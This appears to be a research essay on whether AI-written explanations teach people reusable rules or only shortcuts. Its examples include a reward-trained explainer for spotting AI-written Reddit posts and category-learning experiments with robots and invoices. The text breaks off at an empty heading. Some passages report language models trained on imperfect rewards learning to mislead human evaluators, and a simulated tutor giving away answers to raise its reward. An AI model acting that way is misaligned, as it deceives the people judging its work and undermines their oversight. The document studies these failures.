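# Testing whether AI explanations teach people rules that carry over to new decisions

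## What it means for an explanation to teach a reusable rule

Language models can explain their answers, for example by writing a few sentences on why a loan looks risky or listing the features that mark a product review as fake. People read these explanations while making their own decisions, and researchers measure whether those decisions become more accurate. If they do, the explanation may have taught readers a rule that holds wherever the same kind of decision comes up, or it may have given them a cue that works on the cases in the study but fails elsewhere. The difference matters most when people must keep making decisions after the cases change or the AI system is gone.

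The same problem arises when one person teaches another. Suppose an experienced coach is teaching a trainee to inspect cast metal brackets in a factory. He picks up a bracket, calls it sound or faulty, and adds a remark, such as that a crack runs out of the bolt hole. He wants her to learn that a crack touching a bolt hole makes a bracket faulty, because the hole bears the load. That relation between a feature and the correct decision is the *taught rule*. But if nearly all of this month's faulty brackets came from one worn mould that also leaves a dull finish, the trainee can do well by rejecting dull brackets. Relying on dullness is a *shortcut*, a way to decide correctly on the brackets she practised on without using the taught rule. Remembering individual brackets would be a shortcut too.

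The coach in this story is the *explainer*, usually a language model in the research described here. The trainee is the *recipient*, and the brackets they go through together are the *taught items*. To find out what she has learned, the factory could test her on unseen brackets from the same bin, called *ordinary held-out items*. Dullness still goes along with cracks in these brackets, so a good score wouldn't show whether she learned the rule or the shortcut. *Probe items* are unseen brackets that differ from the taught ones in a planned way, such as dull brackets without a crack or bright ones from a new mould with a crack at the bolt hole.

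Suppose dullness matches the correct verdict on 90% of the brackets in the bin but only 50% of those in the probe set. A trainee who judges by dullness alone would then score 90% on ordinary held-out items and 50% on probe items, no better than chance. A trainee who applies the crack rule but misreads one bracket in ten would score 90% on both, so the held-out scores alone couldn't distinguish the two trainees.

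### Three claims an explanation can support

If a coach's remark helps a trainee judge the bracket in front of them, the factory can claim that people decide better while they have the explanation. That may be enough for a tool that will always show its explanations, but it is not evidence of learning. The remark may simply have given away the verdict, a problem known as answer leakage, in which case the trainee could judge this bracket correctly without learning anything about brackets in general.

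The remark can also help the next day, when the coach is away and she works through more brackets from the same bin. An *unaided test* measures this kind of benefit by giving recipients ordinary held-out items after the explanations and the AI system have been removed. A good result is evidence that they learned something that works on items from that source, but it doesn't show whether they learned the rule or relied on the dull finish. The difference might not matter to a factory that will only ever use the one worn mould.

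Help with brackets of a kind she never practised on is a stronger claim, and it needs an unaided test on probe items. Even then the claim reaches only as far as the planned difference does. Success with brackets from a new mould is some evidence that she learned about cracks and bolt holes, and hardly any that she could inspect welded pipes. (Researchers who study learning call the small step near transfer and the large one far transfer.)

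The experiments with people described below all measured whether an explanation helped participants with a decision they made while it was on the screen. They are good evidence on whether explanations change decisions, but only indirect evidence on whether anyone learned a rule.

### The explanation effect

To say that an explanation helped, one has to say compared with what. The *explanation effect* is the accuracy of recipients who had explanations minus the accuracy of comparable people who had none, on the same items:

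explanation effect = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define a more general version, which they call the behavioral value of explanation. It is the average score of people who see the item, the AI's prediction and the explanation, minus the average score of people who see only the item and the prediction, so it can be negative. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. If a correct decision scores one point and a wrong one scores zero, the value is the difference in accuracy between the groups.

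An experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why the choice of comparison group matters. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. Some also saw the recommendation of a simulated AI, which was right three times in four. The 18 people without any AI were correct 46% of the time, compared with 68% for the 19 who saw only the recommendation and 74% for the 65 who saw the recommendation with an explanation. The explanation effect is the difference between the last two groups, 6 percentage points. The difference between the explanation group and the people without any AI is 28 points, but 22 of those came with the recommendation alone.

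The effect of explanations on accuracy varies a good deal from task to task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six questions in ten. People answered 48.5% correctly when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation, though each group had only 20 people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues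 reanalysed an older experiment on beer reviews and found that explanations arguing for both possible answers had lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

A positive effect may not come from the content of the explanation. In one study covered by the same reanalysis, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had counted most in the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights cannot show people which words give a fake review away, so that gain must have another source, perhaps closer reading. The 10-point gain would therefore be a badly misleading measure of what people learned about deceptive writing.

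Guo and colleagues also prove that some explanations can't help a perfect reasoner who already knows how the features of items relate to the correct decisions. Once this reasoner has seen the item and the AI's prediction, an explanation computed from those two things is worthless, because it holds no further information about the item. If people benefit from such an explanation, it is because they don't know the relation or fail to apply it. The trainee, for example, could see the crack before the coach spoke, but she learned from his remark that it mattered. A remark about the dull finish would also improve her decisions, but only as long as she stayed with the same bin.

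### Why developers reward decisions and not approval

Developers commonly improve a language model's output with reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each output a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They have often based the reward on approval, measured by which of two outputs people prefer, but this is a doubtful target for explanations.

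Much of the evidence comes from the food experiment, in which the 65 people who received explanations saw two kinds. Rule-style explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised as the main nutrients and related them to the fat threshold. Example-based explanations showed four plates that the AI treated as similar. The AI with rule-style explanations was preferred by 63% of participants, trusted more by 65% and found more helpful by 68%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, but when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people were correct 48% of the time with rule-style explanations and 63% with examples. A developer relying on the ratings would therefore have chosen the explanations that left people worse at catching mistakes.

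Buçinca and colleagues concluded that subjective ratings did not predict performance. I think this slightly overstates their results, since participants also rated the AI as more helpful with explanations than without (3.78 against 3.26 on a five-point scale), and in that comparison the ratings agreed in direction with performance. But the ratings did not predict which of two kinds of explanation led to better performance, and a reward based on preference relies on comparisons of that kind.

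Later studies found similar gaps. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge an AI's answers to hard exam problems, half of which were wrong. Participants rated arguments written afterwards to support the answer as helpful in 83% of cases, but rated the reasoning text the AI produced while working out the answer as helpful in only 56.5%. Accuracy was 58.3% with the arguments, 60.4% with the reasoning text and 53.8% with no explanation. Each group had 25 people who judged eight problems each, so the two-point difference in accuracy amounts to about four judgments and is weak evidence. Still, people found the arguments helpful 26 points more often than the reasoning text, with no visible gain in accuracy. In a study of visual puzzles with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues found that adding an explanation to the AI's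 answer raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports that users were most satisfied with rule-based explanations, although counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed the prediction, helped their performance. According to the literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), how explainable people find a system correlates strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

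On the LSAT questions, the explanations that people rated highest also helped most, so the gap between ratings and helpfulness does not always appear. But ratings alone are not enough to tell whether it is present in a given case.

Training can make this worse. In the experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model trained on an imperfect reward learned to exploit its human evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong. Training on whether the answers were actually correct had fewer such side effects but did little for the explanations. On question answering, the explanations were mostly unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure, because the reward had depended only on the model's answer. If the aim is for people to decide well, the obvious remedy is to reward explanations when people decide correctly. Shu, Guo and colleagues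 (2026) make this argument in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* and have trained an explainer that way, using a model of people's recorded decisions to supply the reward.

Training an explainer on people's decisions is better than training it on their approval, but the reward doesn't measure why people decided correctly. In its general form, the reward is the average share of correct decisions that people from a fixed population make when shown items from a fixed source, each with its explanation. Anything that helps those people decide correctly on those items raises that share, whether it is a clear statement of the rule, a pointer to the dull finish, wording that hints at the verdict, or a phrase that this particular group happens to associate with the right answer. An ordinary held-out test computes the same average on fresh items from the same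 source, so it can't separate these causes either. An explainer trained on decisions won't necessarily teach shortcuts, but a high reward doesn't rule them out.

### What the person learned and how the model reasoned

Another line of research is about whether explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they accurately reflect the reasoning that led to the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because fluent and persuasive text can misdescribe that reasoning.

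An explanation's faithfulness doesn't determine whether it teaches the right rule. Perhaps the coach recognises faulty brackets by their sound and thinks of the crack only when he has to give a reason. His remark about the crack is then unfaithful, but the trainee still learns the right rule from it. Another coach might sort by dullness and say so, which would be a faithful explanation that teaches a shortcut. Guo and colleagues make the general point that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding.

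*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own decisions helped other models predict its behaviour, and found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A recipient who predicted the model perfectly would reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes, whereas a test of the taught rule scores people against the correct decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are questionably faithful, and notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. That is a serious problem for someone auditing the model, but a much smaller one for someone who wants to know whether the trainee can inspect brackets.

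People also cannot be relied on to notice which explanations are faithful. In the study by Palod and colleagues, 83% of responses rated the arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, even though the arguments came from a different model than the one that had solved the problems. Even people's preferences depend on whether they are predicting the AI's decision or making their own. When Buçinca and colleagues asked a separate group of 183 people to predict what the AI would decide about each plate, 62% preferred the example-based explanations, which most participants had liked less when making the decision themselves.

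## What an ordinary held-out test shows: an explainer trained on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues tested their idea of rewarding correct human decisions on a task that most people do badly, telling whether a person or a language model wrote a short social-media post. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants could not recognise AI-written self-descriptions. People over 50 were right 53% of the time and younger people 51%. Non-experts in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) were also close to chance on articles, but five experts were highly accurate without any extra training. People can evidently learn to tell the difference, at least for articles, and a good explanation might teach them how.

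The explainer in this study writes two to six hints that all begin with "Look for", but it never states a verdict. The reader then chooses between "human-written" and "AI-written". Shu and colleagues wanted people to check each hint against the text rather than anchor on a stated answer.

### From people's decisions to a reward

The human-written texts were posts from Reddit, a website of discussion forums. A language model summarised each post in one to three sentences and then turned the summary into a new post of a set length. This gave 4,520 texts, half of them AI-written. Shu and colleagues used 60% of the texts to collect people's decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final trial. They kept each post and its AI rewrite in the same portion, so no text in the trial had its counterpart in the explainer's training data.

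In the collection phase, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions. They read each text alongside hints from a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and saw the right answer after each decision. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely above chance. Their accuracy was 56% to 66% on human-written texts but only 37% to 47% on AI-written ones, depending on which model wrote the hints. The models often pointed to informal, human-sounding features no matter who had written the text. People already associate warm and genuine language with human authors, according to the 2022 experiments, so a hint about warmth in an AI-written post encourages a mistake they are prone to make.

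Training an explainer takes far more decisions than people could supply, because every new set of hints needs a score. Shu and colleagues therefore fitted a *simulated recipient* to the decisions they had collected. Given a text and a set of hints, it outputs the probability that a person would answer "AI-written". Its predicted answer matched 71.0% of individual decisions. When they fitted it without the hints, the figure fell to 60.8%, so its predictions depend on what the hints say.

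They compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score from always predicting the majority answer for each combination of text and hints. That ceiling is a poor benchmark because the majority answers are scored on the same decisions used to calculate them, with only about 3.9 decisions per combination. Even if people had made four decisions per combination by tossing a coin, the majority answer would have matched about 69% of them. The drop to 60.8% is better evidence that the simulated recipient captured something about hints.

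The reward for a set of hints uses the simulated recipient's prediction and the true answer, which the explainer itself never receives:

reward = 1 + log(predicted chance that a person decides correctly)

With the natural logarithm, the reward is 1 for a predicted chance of 100%, 0.31 for 50% and −1.3 for 10%. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.69, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12, so training most strongly discourages hints that mislead people. A floor of −5 limits the loss from any one set of hints, but it applies only when the predicted chance is below 1%. Shu and colleagues have not yet compared this reward with the plain probability, which would match average accuracy more directly.

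Two penalties keep the hints short and normal. The first subtracts 0.001 from the score for each token (a word or part of a word), so a hundred extra tokens lower the score unless they raise the predicted chance enough, for example from 50% to about 55%. The second, with a weight of 0.04, grows as the explainer's output becomes less like what the original model would have written. For each text, the explainer wrote eight sets of hints, and training made the higher-scoring sets more likely.

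### Simulated recipients as a source of reward

An explainer trained this way learns what works on the simulated recipient, which may not work on people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents trained to handle requests from a customer played by a language model. When that model gave very predictable replies, the agents' training reward rose quickly and stayed high. But when a different model played the customer, their performance on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Agents trained with a more varied customer earned lower rewards, but their performance held up better with the new one.

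A second simulated recipient reveals this kind of failure only if it doesn't share the first one's quirks. *MIMESIS* (2026) used a panel of nine simulated users but still lists biases shared between model families as a risk, and it did not test transfer to real users.

A reward can also rise for the wrong reason when the simulated recipient is fairly realistic. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a simulated student solved a maths problem with its conversation with an AI tutor still in view, and a separate judge checked for leaked answers. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out that telling the student the answer is the easiest way to raise such a reward. They instead gave the simulated student a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said. They also withheld the reward whenever the tutor made a factual error or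 gave away the solution. When they dropped those two conditions, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, up from 31%, yet the student's learning gain barely changed (0.23 against 0.25). The comparison used one training run per version and no human learners, but it shows that a simulated student's success, even on a new problem, doesn't necessarily show whether the tutor taught the student or gave away the solution.

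Shu and colleagues score their hints on decisions made while the hints are visible, so their reward leaves at least as much room for hints that give people the answer instead of teaching them a rule. Its advantage is that it is based on real people's decisions. To test how much this matters, they repeated the procedure with a language model making the 21,263 decisions instead of people. The model was right 76.4% of the time, probably because it could already recognise AI-written text. Its decisions are therefore a poor guide to which hints mislead people, and the explainer trained on them did worse in the trial.

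Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, report a similar advantage for chess tutors. They fitted a simulated student to real players' records and used it to reward a tutor's advice. Competitive players judged 90.5% of that tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. However, only the first tutor's reward also penalized misdescribing the board, which could account for much of the difference. The study also didn't measure whether anyone played better after reading the advice. The trial by Shu and colleagues is stronger on this point because it measured people's own decisions.

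### The trial with people

Shu and colleagues recruited 693 people from the same population as before, though they don't state that they excluded anyone who had taken part in the collection phase. They randomly assigned each person to hints from one of four explainers, all built on the same language model. Two were the explainers trained on people's decisions and on a language model's decisions. The third was rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself, and the fourth was trained on the preferences of a language model acting as judge. People made 7,455 decisions about the 678 texts in the final portion. Shu and colleagues estimated the accuracies below.

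| Training signal for the explainer | People | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's decisions | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| A language model's decisions | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The explainer's own verdicts | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A language model judge's preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The explainer trained on people's decisions beat the best alternative by 8.6 percentage points, and their 95% intervals (60.4% to 66.8% and 50.9% to 59.2%) do not overlap. The raw accuracies, 65.6% and 55.3%, differ by a similar amount.

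Several features of the design make this result credible. The texts were new to the explainer, and all 678 appeared in every group, so no group had an easier set. Each person judged about 11 texts and each text received about 11 judgments, so the 7,455 decisions are not independent. The statistical model accounts for this with separate random effects for people and for texts, so a few sharp readers or easy texts can't produce the difference by themselves. Because people made the decisions, the gain can't be merely an artifact of the simulated recipient.

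If everyone had the same chance of landing in each group, chance alone would almost never produce groups of 230 and 119 people. Either the odds differed or some groups lost more people before their first recorded decision, and only such losses would be a problem. The average number of texts per person was similar in all groups, between 10.2 and 11.6, which is some evidence against large differences in who gave up.

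Most of the gain came from AI-written texts. Compared with the next-best explainer, the improvement was 12.5 points on AI-written texts and 4.8 points on human-written ones, where the difference was not statistically significant. Shu and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as similar for both kinds of text. People in the other three groups did worse than chance on AI-written texts. For the group whose explainer was trained on a judge's preferences, an obvious possible cause is that the judge had preferred hints about human-sounding features for 83.6% of the AI-written texts.

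The difference of about 12 points between 63.7% and the 51.3% from the collection phase can't simply be credited to the training, because the two figures come from different people reading different texts, with no random assignment between them. Everyone in the collection phase had hints, so 51.3% isn't the accuracy of people without them either. The trial also had no group without hints, so it doesn't measure an explanation effect as defined earlier. Adding a group that read the same 678 texts without hints would make it possible to measure that effect.

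### What the result leaves open

The trial supports the claim that people judge these posts better with this explainer's hints than with the alternatives, and Shu and colleagues claim little more. The gaps described here give no reason to doubt that claim, but they limit what anyone can infer about whether readers learned a rule.

The test's biggest limitation is that the hints were on the screen during every decision. The explainer wrote new hints for each of the 678 posts, so readers never had to carry anything over from one post to the next. In effect, the held-out test showed that the explainer could handle posts it had not trained on, but it didn't test what readers could do by themselves. Readers' accuracy rose by roughly 2 points for every ten posts, but that could be from practice at using hints as easily as from learning about AI writing.

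A test without hints would close this gap. After judging a block of posts with hints, the same people would judge new posts without them. If they see the right answers during the first block, the comparison group should see them too, but without the hints. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick out the AI-written text in each pair, either with immediate feedback or with none until the end. Feedback alone was enough for people to improve, so without that comparison group, researchers could credit the hints for what people learned from the feedback.

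A test without hints would also help with answer leakage, because, as Shu and colleagues note, a "Look for" hint can imply the answer without stating it. Their example is an AI-written post that describes feeling "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. Describing the phrase as a neatly balanced emotional contrast suggests that a machine wrote it, while describing the same words as informal emotive language suggests that a person did.

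The trained explainer seems to have picked up this habit. One AI-written post in the paper's appendix asks for help with a student project and contains the sentence "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me". The explainer trained on people's decisions described this as a carefully balanced disclaimer, while the one trained on a language model's decisions described it as a sign of clear boundaries about academic integrity. The first explainer's other hints for this post used the words "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured", all of which are on Shu and colleagues' list of words that suggest AI authorship. This is one example, chosen for display, but it shows how an adjective can convey the verdict on a post.

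Some of the numbers also fit this reading. In the collection phase, before any training, people were right on 65.3% of AI-written texts when the hints used machine-like descriptions and on 37.3% when they used human-like ones. After training, raw accuracy on AI-written texts was 63.0%. An explainer that had learned only to recognise AI-written posts and describe them in machine-like terms could plausibly have achieved that. Recognising them would not have been hard, since the version rewarded for its own verdicts reached 85.7% accuracy on test texts. But Shu and colleagues caution that the collection-phase comparison is observational. A machine-like description can also be true and worth learning. If readers learn to notice calibrated appeals for themselves, they should still do better once the hints are gone. Researchers could also measure the leak directly, for instance by having people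 guess the answer from the hints alone.

A remaining gap is that every human-written text was a Reddit post, so the hints may depend on habits of that site, such as asides in brackets and direct appeals to other users. A probe set from another source, such as product reviews or job applications, would show whether the hints still help. There is some reason to doubt it, because in *C-ReD* (2026) automatic detectors of AI text performed best on the kind of text they had trained on and very unevenly on other kinds. People may well be more flexible than these detectors, but nobody has tested that for readers of these hints.

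All the AI-written texts came from one rewriting model, so the test needs a probe set written by another model from the same Reddit posts. The evidence from detectors is again discouraging, and it is a poor basis for prediction. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compared two detectors of Chinese AI text and found that training on GPT's output gave the best transfer to other models' texts for one detector and the worst for the other. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) is a useful model for such tests because it varies the prompt, the generating model and the dataset in separate comparisons. If accuracy falls, the experimenter can tell which change caused it.

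The rewriting model was instructed to avoid bullet points, emojis and words in groups of three, and it was given only a short summary, which left out most of the personal detail in the original posts. Missing detail may therefore have marked a post as AI-written only because of how the researchers made it. The trained explainer does use this cue, and its explanation of the student's post directs readers to broad technical references without concrete details. To test whether readers come to rely on the cue, the researchers could have the same model rewrite full posts with every detail kept. Readers who had learned to treat vagueness as a sign of AI would then mistake many of the rewrites for human writing.

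## Stating the rule and the shortcuts that could pass for it

The fully detailed rewrites of Reddit posts would be useful probe items because readers who rely on missing detail would judge them differently from readers who have learned how AI text sounds. Designing probe items mostly means finding disagreements like this. To find them, a researcher has to write down the taught rule and each shortcut that would score as well on the taught items.

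Suppose an explainer helps clerks spot fraudulent invoices. An invoice is fraudulent if the bank account is new and the amount is unusually high. Otherwise, it is genuine. The researcher should define both conditions precisely enough that two people would label every invoice the same way, for instance by counting an account as new for its first 60 days. In the invoices used for teaching, every fraudulent one also happens to contain an urgent demand for payment, and no genuine one does.

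Account, amount and wording can each take two values, which makes eight kinds of invoice. The clerks see only four of them during teaching, because every fraudulent invoice they see is worded urgently and every genuine one calmly. Three hypothetical clerks could respond differently to this teaching. One applies the rule, one rejects whatever sounds urgent, and one remembers which suppliers were fraudulent and tosses a coin when the supplier is new.

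| Test items | Applies the rule | Goes by urgent wording | Remembers suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices seen during teaching | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New suppliers, familiar kinds | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| New suppliers, the four unseen kinds | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The middle row is the ordinary held-out test. It exposes the clerk who memorised suppliers, but the other two score the same however many invoices they judge. Their scores differ only on the unseen kinds of invoice, where the wording always points to the wrong verdict. The unseen kinds must also come from new suppliers. If the suppliers were familiar, the third clerk would repeat old verdicts, and his score would depend on how often those still happened to be right.

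### Why one average is not enough

Each of the four unseen kinds could be fraudulent or genuine without contradicting anything the clerks saw, so the taught rule is one of 2⁴ = 16 rules for the three features that score 100% on the taught items. Some of the others are natural, such as rejecting urgent invoices with a new account, or rejecting an invoice only when all three warning signs are present.

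| Unseen kind of invoice | Taught rule | Urgent wording | New account and urgent | All three signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account, high amount, calm | Fraud | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| New account, normal amount, urgent | Genuine | Fraud | Fraud | Genuine |
| Old account, high amount, urgent | Genuine | Fraud | Genuine | Genuine |
| Old account, normal amount, urgent | Genuine | Fraud | Genuine | Genuine |
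| Accuracy if all four are equally common | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

A clerk who looks for a new account and urgent wording scores 50%, just like the one who tosses a coin. A group made up half of rule users and half of wording users would also average 50%. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs each person's accuracy on each kind of invoice.

The clerk who waits for all three signs scores 75%, which looks like reasonable transfer, but he approves every politely worded fraud. A clerk who approves everything would give the same answers on these four kinds. The familiar kinds distinguish the two clerks, because the one who approves everything gets the frauds wrong there too. A probe set therefore doesn't replace the ordinary held-out items.

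### An experiment with competing rules built in

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, used a similar design to study how explaining affects learning. They showed 150 people eight cartoon robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape correctly predicted the category of 75% of the robots. Foot shape predicted it for all eight, because glorps had pointy feet and drents had flat feet, but this pattern was harder to notice because no two robots had the same feet.

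Each robot stayed on the screen for 50 seconds. Half of the participants typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half described it. They then sorted new robots from memory. Eight of these combined familiar features in new ways, so the foot rule, the body rule and overall resemblance to the studied robots gave conflicting answers. People could still sort them all correctly by remembering which feet had belonged to glorps. Williams and Lombrozo therefore added eight robots with feet that participants hadn't seen before. To sort these correctly, people needed the general idea of pointy and flat feet.

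When asked afterwards what distinguished the two groups of robots, 26 of the 75 explainers and 6 of the 75 describers gave the foot rule, while 14 explainers and 40 describers gave the body rule. The explainers were also significantly more accurate on the robots with new feet. The most common scores on those robots were 0% and 100%, as expected if people consistently used either body shape or foot shape, so the group averages combined two very different kinds of learner.

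The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, which suggests that attention to the right feature wasn't enough to find the rule. In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo told all 240 participants in advance that they would have to sort new robots. Of the 120 people who explained, 48 gave the foot rule as their answer, compared with 16 of the 120 who only thought aloud. These participants produced explanations, whereas recipients of AI explanations read them, so the experiments are a better guide to designing a test than to how much an AI's explanation will teach.

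### Rules and remembered examples

A clerk who remembers only the names of suppliers is an extreme case. A more realistic clerk might compare a new invoice with similar ones he remembers and give the verdict that most of them had. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people sort things into categories in this way, without using any summary of the category. In their theory, the chance that a person calls an invoice fraudulent is

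chance of "fraud" = similarity to remembered frauds ÷ similarity to all remembered invoices

where each similarity is a sum over the remembered items. The similarity of two items starts at 1 and shrinks by some factor between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. Medin and Schaffer use a factor of 0.3 in one illustration.

Suppose the clerk remembers one invoice of each taught kind and now sees a fraudulent one that is calm, with a new account and a high amount. It differs in one feature from the remembered fraud (similarity 0.3), in one feature from each of two genuine invoices (0.3 each) and in two features from the third (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The chance that he calls it fraudulent is 0.3 ÷ 0.99, or about 30%. By the same formula, his average accuracy is 58% on the four unseen kinds and 92% on the four familiar kinds, so a clerk with no rule could do very well on an ordinary held-out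 test.

Medin and Schaffer tested the theory of remembered examples with cards for which it and rival theories made different predictions. The rivals assumed that people add up the evidence from separate features. In their second experiment, 32 people learned to sort nine cards into categories A and B. The cards showed geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. One A card shared three of its four features with the most typical A pattern, and another shared only two. If people add up evidence, the more typical card should be easier to learn. But the less typical card differed by one feature from two other A cards and from no B card, while the more typical card differed by one feature from one other A card and two B cards. The theory of remembered examples therefore predicts that the less typical card should be easier. People made an average of 3.3 errors on it and 4.9 on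 the more typical card. On the test after training, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The theory also allows people to attend to some features more than others, which makes it harder to distinguish from rule use. If a clerk ignores wording and attends closely to account and amount, a difference in wording hardly reduces the similarity between two invoices, while a difference in account or amount reduces it almost to zero. His verdicts then match the taught rule on all eight kinds of invoice. The probe items above can show which features he relies on, but not whether he applies a rule or compares invoices on the right features. For most purposes the distinction hardly matters, since he decides correctly either way.

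Whether people learned a rule or only remembered examples can matter when new items lie outside the taught range. Erickson and Kruschke (1996), in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions*, taught people to classify items that varied along two dimensions. Most items followed a simple rule about one dimension, but two were exceptions, each with its own label. When people later saw extreme values that had not appeared in training, they followed the rule even if the most similar item they had studied was an exception. A well-established model based purely on remembered examples could not reproduce this result.

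Rules alone could not explain the results either. In Erickson and Kruschke's second experiment, people generalised the rule more strongly when they had seen examples of it more often. Erickson and Kruschke took this as evidence that memory for examples also plays a part. *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) reports a similar pattern in a new experiment, but notes that a modified model of remembered examples had come closer to explaining the earlier results. The invoice test could borrow the method by including an invoice that resembles a known exception but has an amount far above any in the taught items.

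People probably mix the two strategies. According to the review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, they tend to use rules when items are easily confused and remembered examples when items are distinct. The balance also differs between people. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues distinguish learners who memorise examples from learners who look for the underlying regularity. The two groups responded differently outside the trained range.

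*Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2023) proposes that familiar examples can sway people even when they have a perfect rule, especially if two items look alike but belong to different categories, such as a bird and a bat. A clerk who knows the invoice rule might still reject a genuine invoice that looks just like a fraud he remembers. That error is weak evidence that he never learned the rule. Errors on invoices that don't resemble a remembered fraud would be stronger evidence.

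### Finding the shortcuts worth testing

The wording shortcut is obvious in the invoice example because the example was built around it. With real data, the researcher has to look for possible shortcuts, starting with the taught items. A table of how often each feature occurs with each verdict would reveal the urgent wording. The table should include features that nobody meant to teach, such as the invoice's length or its position on the screen. The researcher should also check pairs of features, since the combination of a new account and urgent wording also predicts fraud perfectly.

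The list should also include shortcuts that are nearly as accurate as the rule. A clerk who rejects every invoice for a high amount is wrong on familiar kinds only when the invoice comes from an old account. If such invoices make up 4% of the taught items, he scores 96%, and a test of ordinary size could easily miss the difference.

A table showing how well each feature predicts the category can miss a shortcut that depends on how one example relates to another. In their first experiment, Medin and Schaffer used cards that varied in form, colour, size and position. Position predicted the category no better than any other feature. But two pairs of taught cards differed only in position, and the cards in each pair belonged to opposite categories. Some puzzling answers on new cards led Medin and Schaffer to suspect that people had learned to switch categories whenever a familiar shape moved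 to the other side. They noticed this only in the results, and stopped using position in later experiments.

The researcher can also find candidates in the explanations themselves by listing the phrases that recur and counting how often each accompanies each verdict, as with the machine-like descriptions in the hints about Reddit posts. If the word "pressure" appears in nearly every explanation of a fraudulent invoice, clerks may learn to look for pressure even if the same explanation also states the rule. The researcher can also check how general the wording is. Williams and Lombrozo counted a reference to triangular feet as concrete and one to pointy feet as abstract. They applied this distinction to what participants wrote, but it would also work for an explainer's output. A remark that names one suspicious bank account may be accurate and still teach clerks nothing about new accounts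 in general.

Researchers can also ask recipients what they relied on, preferably after the last test item, since the question might prompt them to look for a rule. Their answers can suggest shortcuts but can't rule them out. In the first robot experiment, 64 of the 150 participants gave an answer that fitted none of the strategies the researchers had in mind. Nobody reported sorting by resemblance to the studied robots, but people may compare items with remembered ones without realizing it.

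Finally, the researcher can turn each candidate into a simple model that predicts people's choices and see which predicts them best. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) did something similar with people who guessed how an AI would label images. Some saw a map of the regions that had most influenced the AI. Yang et al. modelled people as comparing this map with the regions they would have marked themselves, and the model's predictions for each image correlated strongly with participants' answers (0.86). Versions of the model with less psychologically plausible assumptions about similarity did worse, which is better evidence for the theory than the correlation alone. Participants were predicting the AI's label rather than the correct one, but researchers could use the same approach for decisions about invoices.

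Model fitting can't distinguish between candidates that agree on every item. A rule user and a wording user make identical choices on the taught kinds, so even thousands of their decisions would fit both models equally well. A small pilot that includes some of the unseen kinds would be much more informative. It could also reveal people whose choices fit no candidate, which would suggest that the list is incomplete. Automated searches can add candidates, but no method guarantees a complete list.

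### When people apply the rule too widely

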